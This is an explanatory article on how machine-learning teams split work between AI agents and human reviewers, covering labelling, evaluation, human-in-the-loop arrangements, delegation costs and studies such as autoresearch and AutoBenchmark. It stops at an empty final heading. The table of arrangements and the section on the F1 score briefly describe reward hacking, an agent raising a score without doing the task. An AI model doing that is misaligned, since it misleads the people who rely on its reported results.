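# AI agents and human reviewers in machine-learning workflows: dividing the work and overseeing it

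## Agents, human reviewers and the machine-learning pipeline

Machine learning builds software from examples. A team that wants to filter spam collects messages, marks which of them are spam, and fits a statistical model that sorts new messages the same way. The machine-learning pipeline consists of collecting and labelling data, training the model, evaluating it, releasing it, and monitoring it in use. For decades people did most of this work by hand or with scripts they wrote. AI agents now label data, score outputs, write training code and run experiments, while people set the goals, check the results and take responsibility for them.

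An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps without a person directing each one. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. The tools are functions the model can call, for example to run a command or query a database. A chatbot that labels a comment "abusive" produces a single output, whereas an agent told to improve an abuse filter can read the filter's code, change it, start a training run, check the score and try something else.

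Not everyone uses the word "agent" this way. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes finishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and choice of tools. This loose usage causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

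### The pipeline, followed through one example

Suppose a news site needs a model that flags abusive comments. Some publishers will face this task soon, since Google's comment-scoring service, Perspective API, will run only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people on Microsoft's software teams, surveyed 551 more, and described the work in nine stages, from deciding what the model is for to monitoring it after release. Teams may return to earlier stages, for example to collect more data if live comments start to look different from the training data.

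*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) is a well-documented example of how people used to divide this work. The project built a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, using crowd workers for the judgments and ordinary scripts for the rest.

**Defining the task.** Wulczyn and colleagues had to define "personal attack" with a question that different annotators would answer the same way. They tested several wordings on a set of 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. An agent can now draft the wordings and run that comparison, but the site's owners still have to decide what its rules should forbid.

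**Collecting and cleaning data.** The Wikipedia archive held 63 million comments. Only about 1% of a random sample were attacks, too few to train on comfortably, so the researchers added comments written around the time Wikipedia blocked their authors for personal attacks. About 17% of those were attacks. An agent can write and run the extraction script, and may well suggest the second sample itself. But someone has to remember that nearly 12% of the combined comments are attacks, far more than on the site, so a model's score on them may not reflect how it will perform on live traffic.

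**Labelling.** At least ten crowd workers judged each of 115,737 comments. Each worker first had to pass a ten-question test, and further test questions made up a tenth of the work. Agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Language models can now label training data in place of people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and model labels for TikTok hate speech. With 3,800 labels from each source, classifiers trained on one language model's labels matched or slightly outperformed those trained on human labels, while classifiers trained on a second model's labels did slightly worse. With 24,774 labels from the better model, which cost about a tenth as much as the human set, the machine-labelled classifiers outperformed the human-labelled ones on three of the four base models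 tested.

Agreement between labellers needs a correction for luck. Two people who call almost everything harmless will agree nearly all the time, whatever their skill. Cohen's kappa makes the correction for a pair of labellers:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of items on which the two agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators looking for personal attacks agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but their kappa was only 0.69. Those figures would fit if each annotator had flagged seven comments. They would then agree by chance on about 87 comments (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.87), and kappa would be (0.96 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.69.

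At the training stage, Wulczyn and colleagues compared eight designs, combining two kinds of model, two ways of cutting text into features and two ways of turning ten votes into one label. They tuned each design with 15 rounds of random search. Training on the fraction of workers who judged a comment to be an attack worked better than training on the majority vote. An agent can now write the variants, launch the runs and choose what to try next. In *MLE Agents* (2026), for instance, an agent generated the changes to an industrial ranking model, while people designed the harness (the software that fixes the agent's tools and rules) and verified the work.

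**Evaluation.** Engineers score the finished model on labelled comments that they kept out of training. Plain accuracy is nearly useless here, since a model that flags nothing is right about 99% of the time on Wikipedia. Two other numbers are more telling. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive comments that the model flags. The F1 score combines them:

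F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and the model flags 120 comments, 80 of them correctly, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. The TikTok comparison used macro F1, which averages the F1 of each class so that the rare class counts as much as the common one.

Wulczyn and colleagues also compared their classifier with crowd workers, using one group of annotators to predict the verdict of another. The classifier did about as well as the pooled judgment of three workers. An agent can compute all of these figures and write the summary, but the scores can't establish whether the test comments represent the comments the site's operators care about.

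**Release.** Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reviewed proposed changes, sometimes exposed them to growing shares of users or ran A/B tests (controlled comparisons of two versions on live users), and kept records in case they had to undo a change. An agent can prepare the change and gather the evidence, leaving a person to decide whether to release the change to users.

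**Monitoring and use.** On large platforms, flagged comments used to go to human moderators. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over most routine review from contract moderators, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). People would still handle complex cases, oversight, training and evaluation. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models had replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025, with more than 90% replacement planned for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

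The results are in dispute. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. To calculate such figures, someone must first decide the right answer for every test post. The Decoder adds that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so a company that keeps few reviewers also has few new decisions to train on or test against.

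### Three traditions behind "human in the loop"

People usually call these arrangements "human in the loop", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, it is a person who must authorise a consequential action, and in machine learning, a person whose input trains the system. These three roles have converged on the person supervising an agent.

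The aviation literature mostly describes how that supervision goes wrong. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Autopilot left pilots to monitor the system, which people do badly, and then required them to take over in emergencies they had not been following, using skills they had practiced less and less. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 were relying on the autopilot when an engine failed. The pilot became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet.

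The debate over weapons produced more precise categories. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes robots that can select targets and use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that act with no human input (out of the loop). It also warns that a weapon with a human on the loop is in effect out of the loop where supervision is very limited, a point that applies well outside warfare.

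In machine learning, the phrase described a role with less authority. In active learning, a method for reducing the number of labels needed, the model selects the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them. That person can improve the model but has no power to stop it.

The weapons categories carry over to a pipeline with little change. A person is in the loop when the work waits for their approval or correction before it continues. A person is on the loop when the agent keeps working while they watch and step in if needed. A person is out of the loop when the agent's output takes effect and nobody can intervene. Teams usually put a person in the loop with checkpoints, fixed points where the agent stops until someone approves, changes or ends the work. The ad-ranking agent in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) has a checkpoint at the boundary of every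 stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses narrower categories based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step or needs consent. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

### Who holds control, and what to measure

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems described as "human in the loop" are actually "AI in the loop". They use "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI makes the decision with human input, such as a video recommender that weighs people's corrections when choosing what to show. In an "AI in the loop" system, a person makes the decision with input from the AI. For example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and an AI system points out that the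 patient has diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or keep it because the pain matters more.

Natarajan and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" differently from Human Rights Watch, which applies the term to weapons. A comment filter that removes posts instantly and retrains on moderators' corrections is human-in-the-loop under the first usage, but at most human-on-the-loop under the second. Anyone reading a claim that a product "keeps a human in the loop" should check whether the system waits for that person before acting.

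A fair test depends on whether the AI or a person makes the decision. Where the AI decides, Natarajan and colleagues accept the usual measures of accuracy, precision and recall. Where a person decides, those measures describe only one component, and the person's reading of the AI's output is another source of error. The test then has to cover the person's decisions and their consequences, and it has to include a comparison with the AI removed, since the process existed before the AI was added. In the comment example, a filter with a better F1 score might not improve moderators' decisions if they ignore the filter's scores or follow them in the wrong cases.

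| Arrangement | How the work runs | With abusive comments | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The agent stops until a person approves or corrects | A removal takes effect only after a moderator confirms it | Wrong removals that the moderator confirms |
| Human on the loop | The agent continues while a person watches | The filter removes posts at once; a moderator can restore them | How many wrong removals the moderator notices, and how soon |
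| Human out of the loop | The agent acts and nobody can intervene | The filter removes posts and nobody looks | The filter's own errors |
| AI in the loop | A person runs the process with AI support | A moderator works through the queue and may consult a score | The moderator's decisions with and without the score |

A single workflow can contain several of these rows. Natarajan and colleagues describe the two kinds of system as nested. In their example, checking for drug interactions is well enough defined to automate, and it is part of a diagnosis that a physician should run.

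### Proposer, checker and decider

It helps to split any shared step into three roles. The proposer produces the output, the checker examines it, and the decider makes the final decision. In the clinic example, the physician proposes a prescription, the AI checks it, and the physician decides. In the ad-ranking system, the agent proposes, and an engineer both checks and decides. If an agent labels comments and then grades its own labels, a person who approves the summary is deciding based on a check that only the agent made.

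Authority to make final decisions can also shift from people to agents without anyone choosing it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes the usual path. A team starts with an agent that only advises, the agent gains the ability to act, and soon it makes the routine decisions while people handle exceptions. The moderator who once decided every case now decides only a few and may not even check the rest.

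Anchoring weakens human review because a suggestion seen first influences the reviewer's own judgment. A moderator who sees "abusive, 92%" before reading a borderline joke is more likely to call the joke abusive. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. In labelling, the shifted judgment goes straight into the training data.

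Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, as when a moderator confirms the label "harmless" on a comment that contains a plain threat. Unlike anchoring, which depends on the order in which things appear and could come from a colleague's opinion, automation bias comes from trust in the machine. Mitchell and colleagues think this trust grows as overseeing weakens the overseer's own skill. Sellen and Horvitz describe two forms of the bias among pilots, who either accepted what the autopilot did or failed to act unless it alerted them. A moderator makes the second mistake by never opening the comments that the filter let through. These lapses are harder to find afterwards than wrong approvals, because a comment that nobody flagged or opened leaves no record of a human decision.

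## Deciding what the agent does and what people decide

Cheng and Cheng describe how authority drifts to agents when nobody decides who should have it. A team can prevent this by deciding in advance, for each step of the pipeline, what the agent does and where a person has the final say. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and agents, recommends keeping a register of every delegated task that lists the degree of autonomy, the reason for it and the agent's record so far. The team should also be able to hand any task back to a person without stigma, because companies under pressure to produce more tend to increase delegation.

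Three questions settle most cases: whether success can be measured easily and reliably, whether someone can undo a mistake, and how much harm a mistake would do compared with the effort of checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, includes similar criteria in a longer list, under the names verifiability, reversibility and criticality. The list also includes subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference. If a publisher wants its comments to stay "civil", the agent can't learn from a test what that means, so a person has to specify it and keep correcting the result.

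### Is there a measure of success?

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks checks on a five-rung ladder. At the top are tests with a definite answer, such as whether a script runs without an error. Next come written rules, such as a requirement that every label come from a permitted list, and then results from actual use, which are reliable but slow. The fourth rung is an AI judge, here a model that scores another model's output against a rubric. The fifth is a person's approval. Agents can work unattended on the top two rungs. Macedo mainly warns against treating an AI judge's opinion as a test result.

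On the news site from the previous section, a program can confirm in a second that the training script finished, and readers' complaints will show over some weeks whether the filter works. The question of whether a sarcastic remark counts as abuse belongs on the bottom two rungs. The F1 score is harder to place because a computer calculates it instantly, but from labels that people or models chose. If the labellers missed sarcasm, an agent that raises F1 may do so by making the filter miss it too.

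### Can someone undo the mistake?

Programmers who write instructions for agents already use reversibility to decide when to require human approval. Many of them now write "loops", specifications that tell an agent when to start, what to achieve, how to check its work and when to stop. Macedo classified all fifty loops in the Loop Library, a public collection. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly before actions that destroy something, touch a live system, spend money or reach outsiders. To check the work, half of the loops rely mainly on tests with a definite answer, a fifth on written rules, 22% on an AI judge, and only one loop on a person.

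In this collection, people mostly approve irreversible actions, and software grades the work. Macedo defends this division with a study of agents that write a plan before acting. Users in the study trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, so asking them to approve the plan would have caught few problems. Macedo concludes that the approval step belongs on the irreversible action. The count is limited because one researcher coded one catalogue, which isn't a random sample, and because a written approval step doesn't show that anybody reads before approving.

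The news site's agent can retrain the filter on a copy of the data as often as needed, because the old version stays on disk. Deleting the original comments, however, cannot be undone. Often the team can make an action safer instead of requiring a person to approve it, for instance by hiding comments for thirty days before deleting them, or by running a new filter alongside the old one without letting the new one remove anything.

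### What do a mistake and a check cost?

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give this question a mathematical form. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to the AI and use the result unchecked, or hand it over and check. If the worker redoes the task after finding an error, checking pays when

(1 − p) × c × (V × h − R) > K

Here p is the chance that the AI gets the task right, c is the chance that the check catches an error, V is the difference in value between success and failure, h is the chance that the person succeeds when redoing the task, R is the cost of redoing it, and K is the cost of the check.

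Suppose 4% of the filter's removals are wrong, a moderator would catch three quarters of those, and each wrong removal costs the site $5 in appeals and lost readers. If restoring a comment costs nothing and always works, each check is worth 0.04 × 0.75 × $5, or 15 cents, which pays for about 22 seconds of a moderator's time at $25 an hour. If only 1% of removals are wrong, the value of a check pays for about five seconds. A better agent therefore makes it harder to justify checking every item, even though each remaining error does as much harm as before.

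The worker and the employer may also get different answers from the same formula. In an illustrative case from Huang and colleagues, a person succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. The gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker who is very poor at spotting the AI's errors has no reason to check its work, and will delegate as soon as doing a task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort (14 × 0.10). The success rate then drops abruptly from 75% to 65%. This leaves the employer worse off, although the worker has acted rationally and without bias. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can make some workers' results worse, because they delegate more.

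The model simplifies how workers decide whether to read something carefully, but it explains why an instruction to "always check" may fail in a team that rewards only speed. *HAIF* addresses this by having teams budget time for checking in advance and record review times, error rates and false approvals.

### Four arrangements

The answers point to one of four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Decider | Where it suits | Typical failure |
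|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes, a person checks | The person | Mistakes are costly or permanent, and a person can recognise them | The person approves without examining, or overrules an AI that was right |
| A person proposes, AI checks | The person | The person is stronger at the task, or success is a matter of judgment | The person takes the AI's silence as proof that nothing is wrong |
| AI proposes, AI checks, a person audits | The checking AI for each item; the person for the process | There are too many items for people to read | Both models make the same mistake, and the audit is too small to reveal it |
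| A person sets the goal, AI runs alone | The AI within its limits; the person for the goal and any use of the result | A cheap, trustworthy measure exists and every step is reversible | The AI raises the score without doing the task (reward hacking) |

A single project will probably use several rows. On the news site, people could write the definition of abuse while an agent searches for comments that the wording handles inconsistently. Agents could then label and cross-check most of the comments, and people could audit a sample. After that, an agent could test training settings overnight by itself, but a person should approve the release.

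### Does adding a person improve the result?

The first row is the usual default, and it has a mixed record. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

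People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one research team that ran the same design on different tasks and got both outcomes. The AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. On the photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

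In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. Those three showed a small average gain that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These experiments are now old, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger successor on generative AI that covers 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects. It again found that people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different sub-tasks, but this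 finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

*AutoAnalysis* is also an example of the table's third row. AI agents screened 15,495 records, selected the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a different family of models, re-examined a sample. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a sanity check and warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

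Some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants made stock decisions with advice from a language model, which worked from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. Averaged over three versions of the problem, they scored 0.534. The study also tested the language model deciding alone and people helped only by the algorithm, and the better of these scored 0.484, so the combination gained about 10%. A team can't assume it will see the same gain, so it should measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together before making a person the decider. If the AI alone scores higher, the team may still keep the person for legal or ethical reasons, but it will know how much performance it is giving up.

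### The case for taking the researcher out

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, makes the strongest case for the fourth row. In March 2026 he set an AI agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, these changes made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. In this system, called "autoresearch", the agent could change only one file of a 630-line codebase, had one metric to improve, and had a fixed time limit for each experiment.

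Critics replied that AutoML, the automated search for better model designs and settings, had done this for years. Kahn notes that AutoML systems tend to choose their changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, rather than using an agent that reads research papers and forms hypotheses. Karpathy replied that one AutoML method, neural architecture search, was far weaker than his agent, which could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

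Andrej Karpathy had tuned the model by hand and thought it was in good shape. He said on the technology podcast No Priors that the agent still found settings he had missed, including the constants of the algorithm that updates the model's weights. Such settings are tedious for a person to tune because changing one can alter the best value of another. He concluded that researchers should set the objective, the metric and the limits, and then, in his words, "remove yourself as the bottleneck". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* also reports his view that researchers at the big laboratories trust their own intuition too much.

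Karpathy himself limits the claim. He told No Priors that you can't hand something to autoresearch if you can't evaluate it, and he finds models worse at anything "softer", such as knowing what a user intended or when to ask. In his version of the laboratory, people still add ideas to a queue, and some of them watch the results and merge the good ones into the main code.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta, want laboratories to aim for "co-improvement", which means building AI to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. They expect this to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and because past breakthroughs took a great deal of human effort and many dead ends. They also expect it to be safer, because a system that improves itself alone may pursue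 a badly specified goal, while people who take part at every step have more chances to change its direction.

Their position paper has no experiments, and its speed argument depends on a gap in skills that they expect to shrink. The safety argument doesn't depend on that gap, but it does depend on having people who can notice when the work is going wrong.

The two sides barely disagree about tuning a training script, since a person chose Karpathy's metric. They disagree more about how much of research resembles that task. Karpathy wants to rebuild the research process so that as much of it as possible runs without people, whereas Weston and Foerster want laboratories to train and test AI specifically for working with people.

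### What human direction added in AutoBenchmark

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which also has Weston as a senior author, reports an experiment on this question. An agent system called AutoBenchmark built benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with grading rules. The agent wrote ten tasks, other models (the "solvers") attempted them, and the agent revised the tasks using the solvers' scores and transcripts, over ten iterations. The aim was a harder benchmark, meaning one with lower solver scores. But impossible or broken tasks also produce low scores, so AI judges reviewed each version and rejected those with defects that the scores couldn't show. Each new iteration started from the hardest version the judges had accepted.

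Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave the agent. At the first and lowest level, the agent chose everything itself. At the second, a person wrote one sentence on what to measure. At the third, a person wrote a detailed specification and picked the source material. At the fourth, the person also advised the agent between iterations.

The table gives solver scores out of 100 for the best accepted version. The directed runs here are for a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism.

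| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed, with sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The one-sentence direction barely changed the first three models' scores, while the detailed direction cut them by 33 to 47 points. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 took no part in the revision loop, so the agent hadn't just found weaknesses specific to the models it was working against. The benefit of detailed direction was smaller on another benchmark, which tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 on that benchmark after the one-sentence direction and 84.4 after the detailed one.

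Li and colleagues tested the effect of advice while the agent was building a third benchmark, about training bugs that lower a model's performance without causing an error. After five iterations the agent had stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. They then split the run into two branches, one that continued unaided and one that received three instructions: give the solvers a job lasting several hours, build it from complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade fixes by how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark ended at 64.2 on the advised branch and 88.1 on the unaided one, and Nemotron at 48.8 and 83.8.

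The experiment is small. Li and colleagues ran the fully autonomous setting once and compared the first two benchmarks against that run. The agent also picked its own subject in that run, so the scores reflect a different topic as well as a lack of direction. The detailed setting combined instructions with hand-picked sources, so it is impossible to tell which helped. Each solver tried each of the ten tasks only once per iteration. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality, so any blind spot it has could affect every stage. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

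Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap is large and also appears in outside models. The finding also fits the first question in the procedure. Benchmark building has a number to optimise, but that number isn't trustworthy on its own, and specific human direction helped there.

### Two papers rejected by the people who knew the question

Agents are even harder to test on research that has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study led from Princeton University, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote as if reviewing for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the problem.

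They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing time for experiments and open access to the web. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day (included in the six) and to ask for a more readable draft.

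The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but did not fault the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped those ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Each agent's pipeline also included AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Each finished with more than half of its usage budget unused.

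Those details suggest that a person's time would count for most at the end of exploration, before the agent discards its most ambitious idea. A checkpoint there would let someone qualified review the decision that went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues did not test such a checkpoint, so this is a conjecture.

The evidence comes from five runs: two pilots, the two main runs, and a repeat of one project using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The repeat showed most of the same faults, although this agent overspent and exhausted its budget in just over two days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely any time soon, and the team warns that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. To guard against this, they surveyed twelve collaborators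 beforehand. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", and nine of eleven wrongly expected them to get stuck in technical errors. The team also released reviews and logs, and planned to repeat the work with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. The rejections therefore apply to the agents of mid-2026 and are little evidence of how long the weakness will last.

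Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much on improving scores. The dispute between Karpathy and the advocates of co-improvement depends largely on that proportion. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team accepts that agents are already speeding up measurable work such as making models more efficient, but expects the remaining work to limit the overall speedup. If agents made half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would run only about 1.98 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100)).

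## Having an agent label data while people check the labels

Labelling is easier for an agent than open-ended research because each decision is small. But there are thousands of decisions, and a model trained on the labels also learns from the wrong ones. Suppose the news site needs labels for 10,000 comments. The team writes guidelines, labels a reference set by hand, and has a language model label all the comments. People then review the model's labels, and the team settles the disagreements.

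### Guidelines, a reference set and disagreements

Guidelines have to settle the cases that a one-line definition leaves open. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people labelled sentences that express an evaluation. The researchers struggled to assess the labels because they did not know which words each annotator had reacted to, or whether the annotator had counted implicit evaluations as well as explicit ones. They recommend stating whether implicit evaluation counts and asking annotators to mark the words behind each label. On the news site, the guidelines would have to specify whether "nice work, genius" is abuse, and an annotator who labelled it as abuse would highlight "genius".

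A model can help find such cases. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at Duolingo, a language-learning company that labels short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as gender, age or diet. Duolingo had about 195,000 labelled texts and only brief guidelines. For each language, the researchers gave GPT-4o up to 50 examples with a label and 50 without it, and used it to look for the cues behind the annotators' choices. Language experts then decided which cues should become rules. The definition of "adult" grew to include professional, financial and civic duties, and "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian.

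Annotators then relabelled about 3,000 texts under the new rules. For gender, agreement between the old and new labels (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian and below 0.1 in English and Chinese. These figures exaggerate the change in the whole collection, because the researchers picked many of the texts for disagreement between the model and the old labels. Still, the old guidelines had clearly let annotators in different languages infer gender differently.

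Next, people label a reference set without the model's help, and the team compares the model's labels with theirs. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a project that classifies the reasoning language models write out, two annotators first labelled 12 samples, and their kappa on one category was only 0.25. After they refined the instructions it rose to 1.00, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on new samples, because they had already worked through those 12. They then labelled 100 more samples independently, and the researchers compared the model's labels with theirs. The researchers dropped two categories on which the model's kappa was below 0.3.

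The comparison should look at each class separately, as *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends, because when abuse is rare, a model can miss much of it and still have high overall accuracy. If the model misses half of the abusive comments, a filter trained on its labels would learn from data that marks half of the abuse as acceptable.

When people disagree with the model or with each other, somebody has to settle the label. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) criticises studies that report only that annotators discussed their disagreements until kappa reached 0.80. Such a report leaves out who changed their label and why, and the discussion may have erased real ambiguity. The paper recommends that teams use low agreement to find unclear definitions, and publish how they reconciled the labels. At Duolingo, a senior expert audited some labels at random, reviewed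 selected cases where the annotator and the model differed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. A team can also keep the disagreement in the data, as Wulczyn and colleagues did when they trained on the fraction of workers who saw an attack.

### What happened when people reviewed a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the review step in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 410 paid annotators through Prolific and collected over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which themes from a fixed list appeared in each excerpt, such as pressure from employers or mistrust of vaccines. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

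The control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw themes chosen by GPT-4 in one of three forms:

- a list after the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, with a heading that disclosed that the tags came from AI
- the suggested themes already highlighted on the form

The researchers also repeated the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

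The suggestions didn't save time as expected. Annotators in the New York control group took an average of 54.3 seconds per excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66.2 and 78.8 seconds. In Boston, the average was 72.2 seconds for the control group and 84.4 seconds with the plain list. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that suggestions slow people down, but it also doesn't support the common claim that reviewing is faster than labelling.

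In New York, annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. The Boston results were similar, except that confidence did not rise significantly. About 11.6% of answers to the built-in test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups, so the annotators had not stopped reading.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions greatly changed the labels annotators chose. Only 40% of GPT-4's labels had majority support when annotators worked without seeing them, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on the format. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance.

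Unaided annotators found the motive "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, which tied it for second most common. This difference would have changed the conclusions of a study of the conversations.

The unaided annotators in the control group weren't necessarily right. Agreement among them was low to moderate, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes they had overlooked. The experiment can't rule this out, because it used their majority view as the standard. Schroeder and colleagues say that a team relying on labels made with the model's help would need to be confident that the model's reading is more correct than people's, which is hard to prove when the task is subjective. They also warn that experts may be harder to sway than crowd workers.

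Annotators don't always defer to the machine's labels. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) examined annotation for FrameNet, a database that describes words by the situations they evoke. The annotators accepted only 6.61% of the machine's labels unchanged and discarded 19.68%, possibly because its first drafts were visibly poor. Here too, machine suggestions saved too little time to be the main reason to use them.

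### Grading a model on labels it influenced

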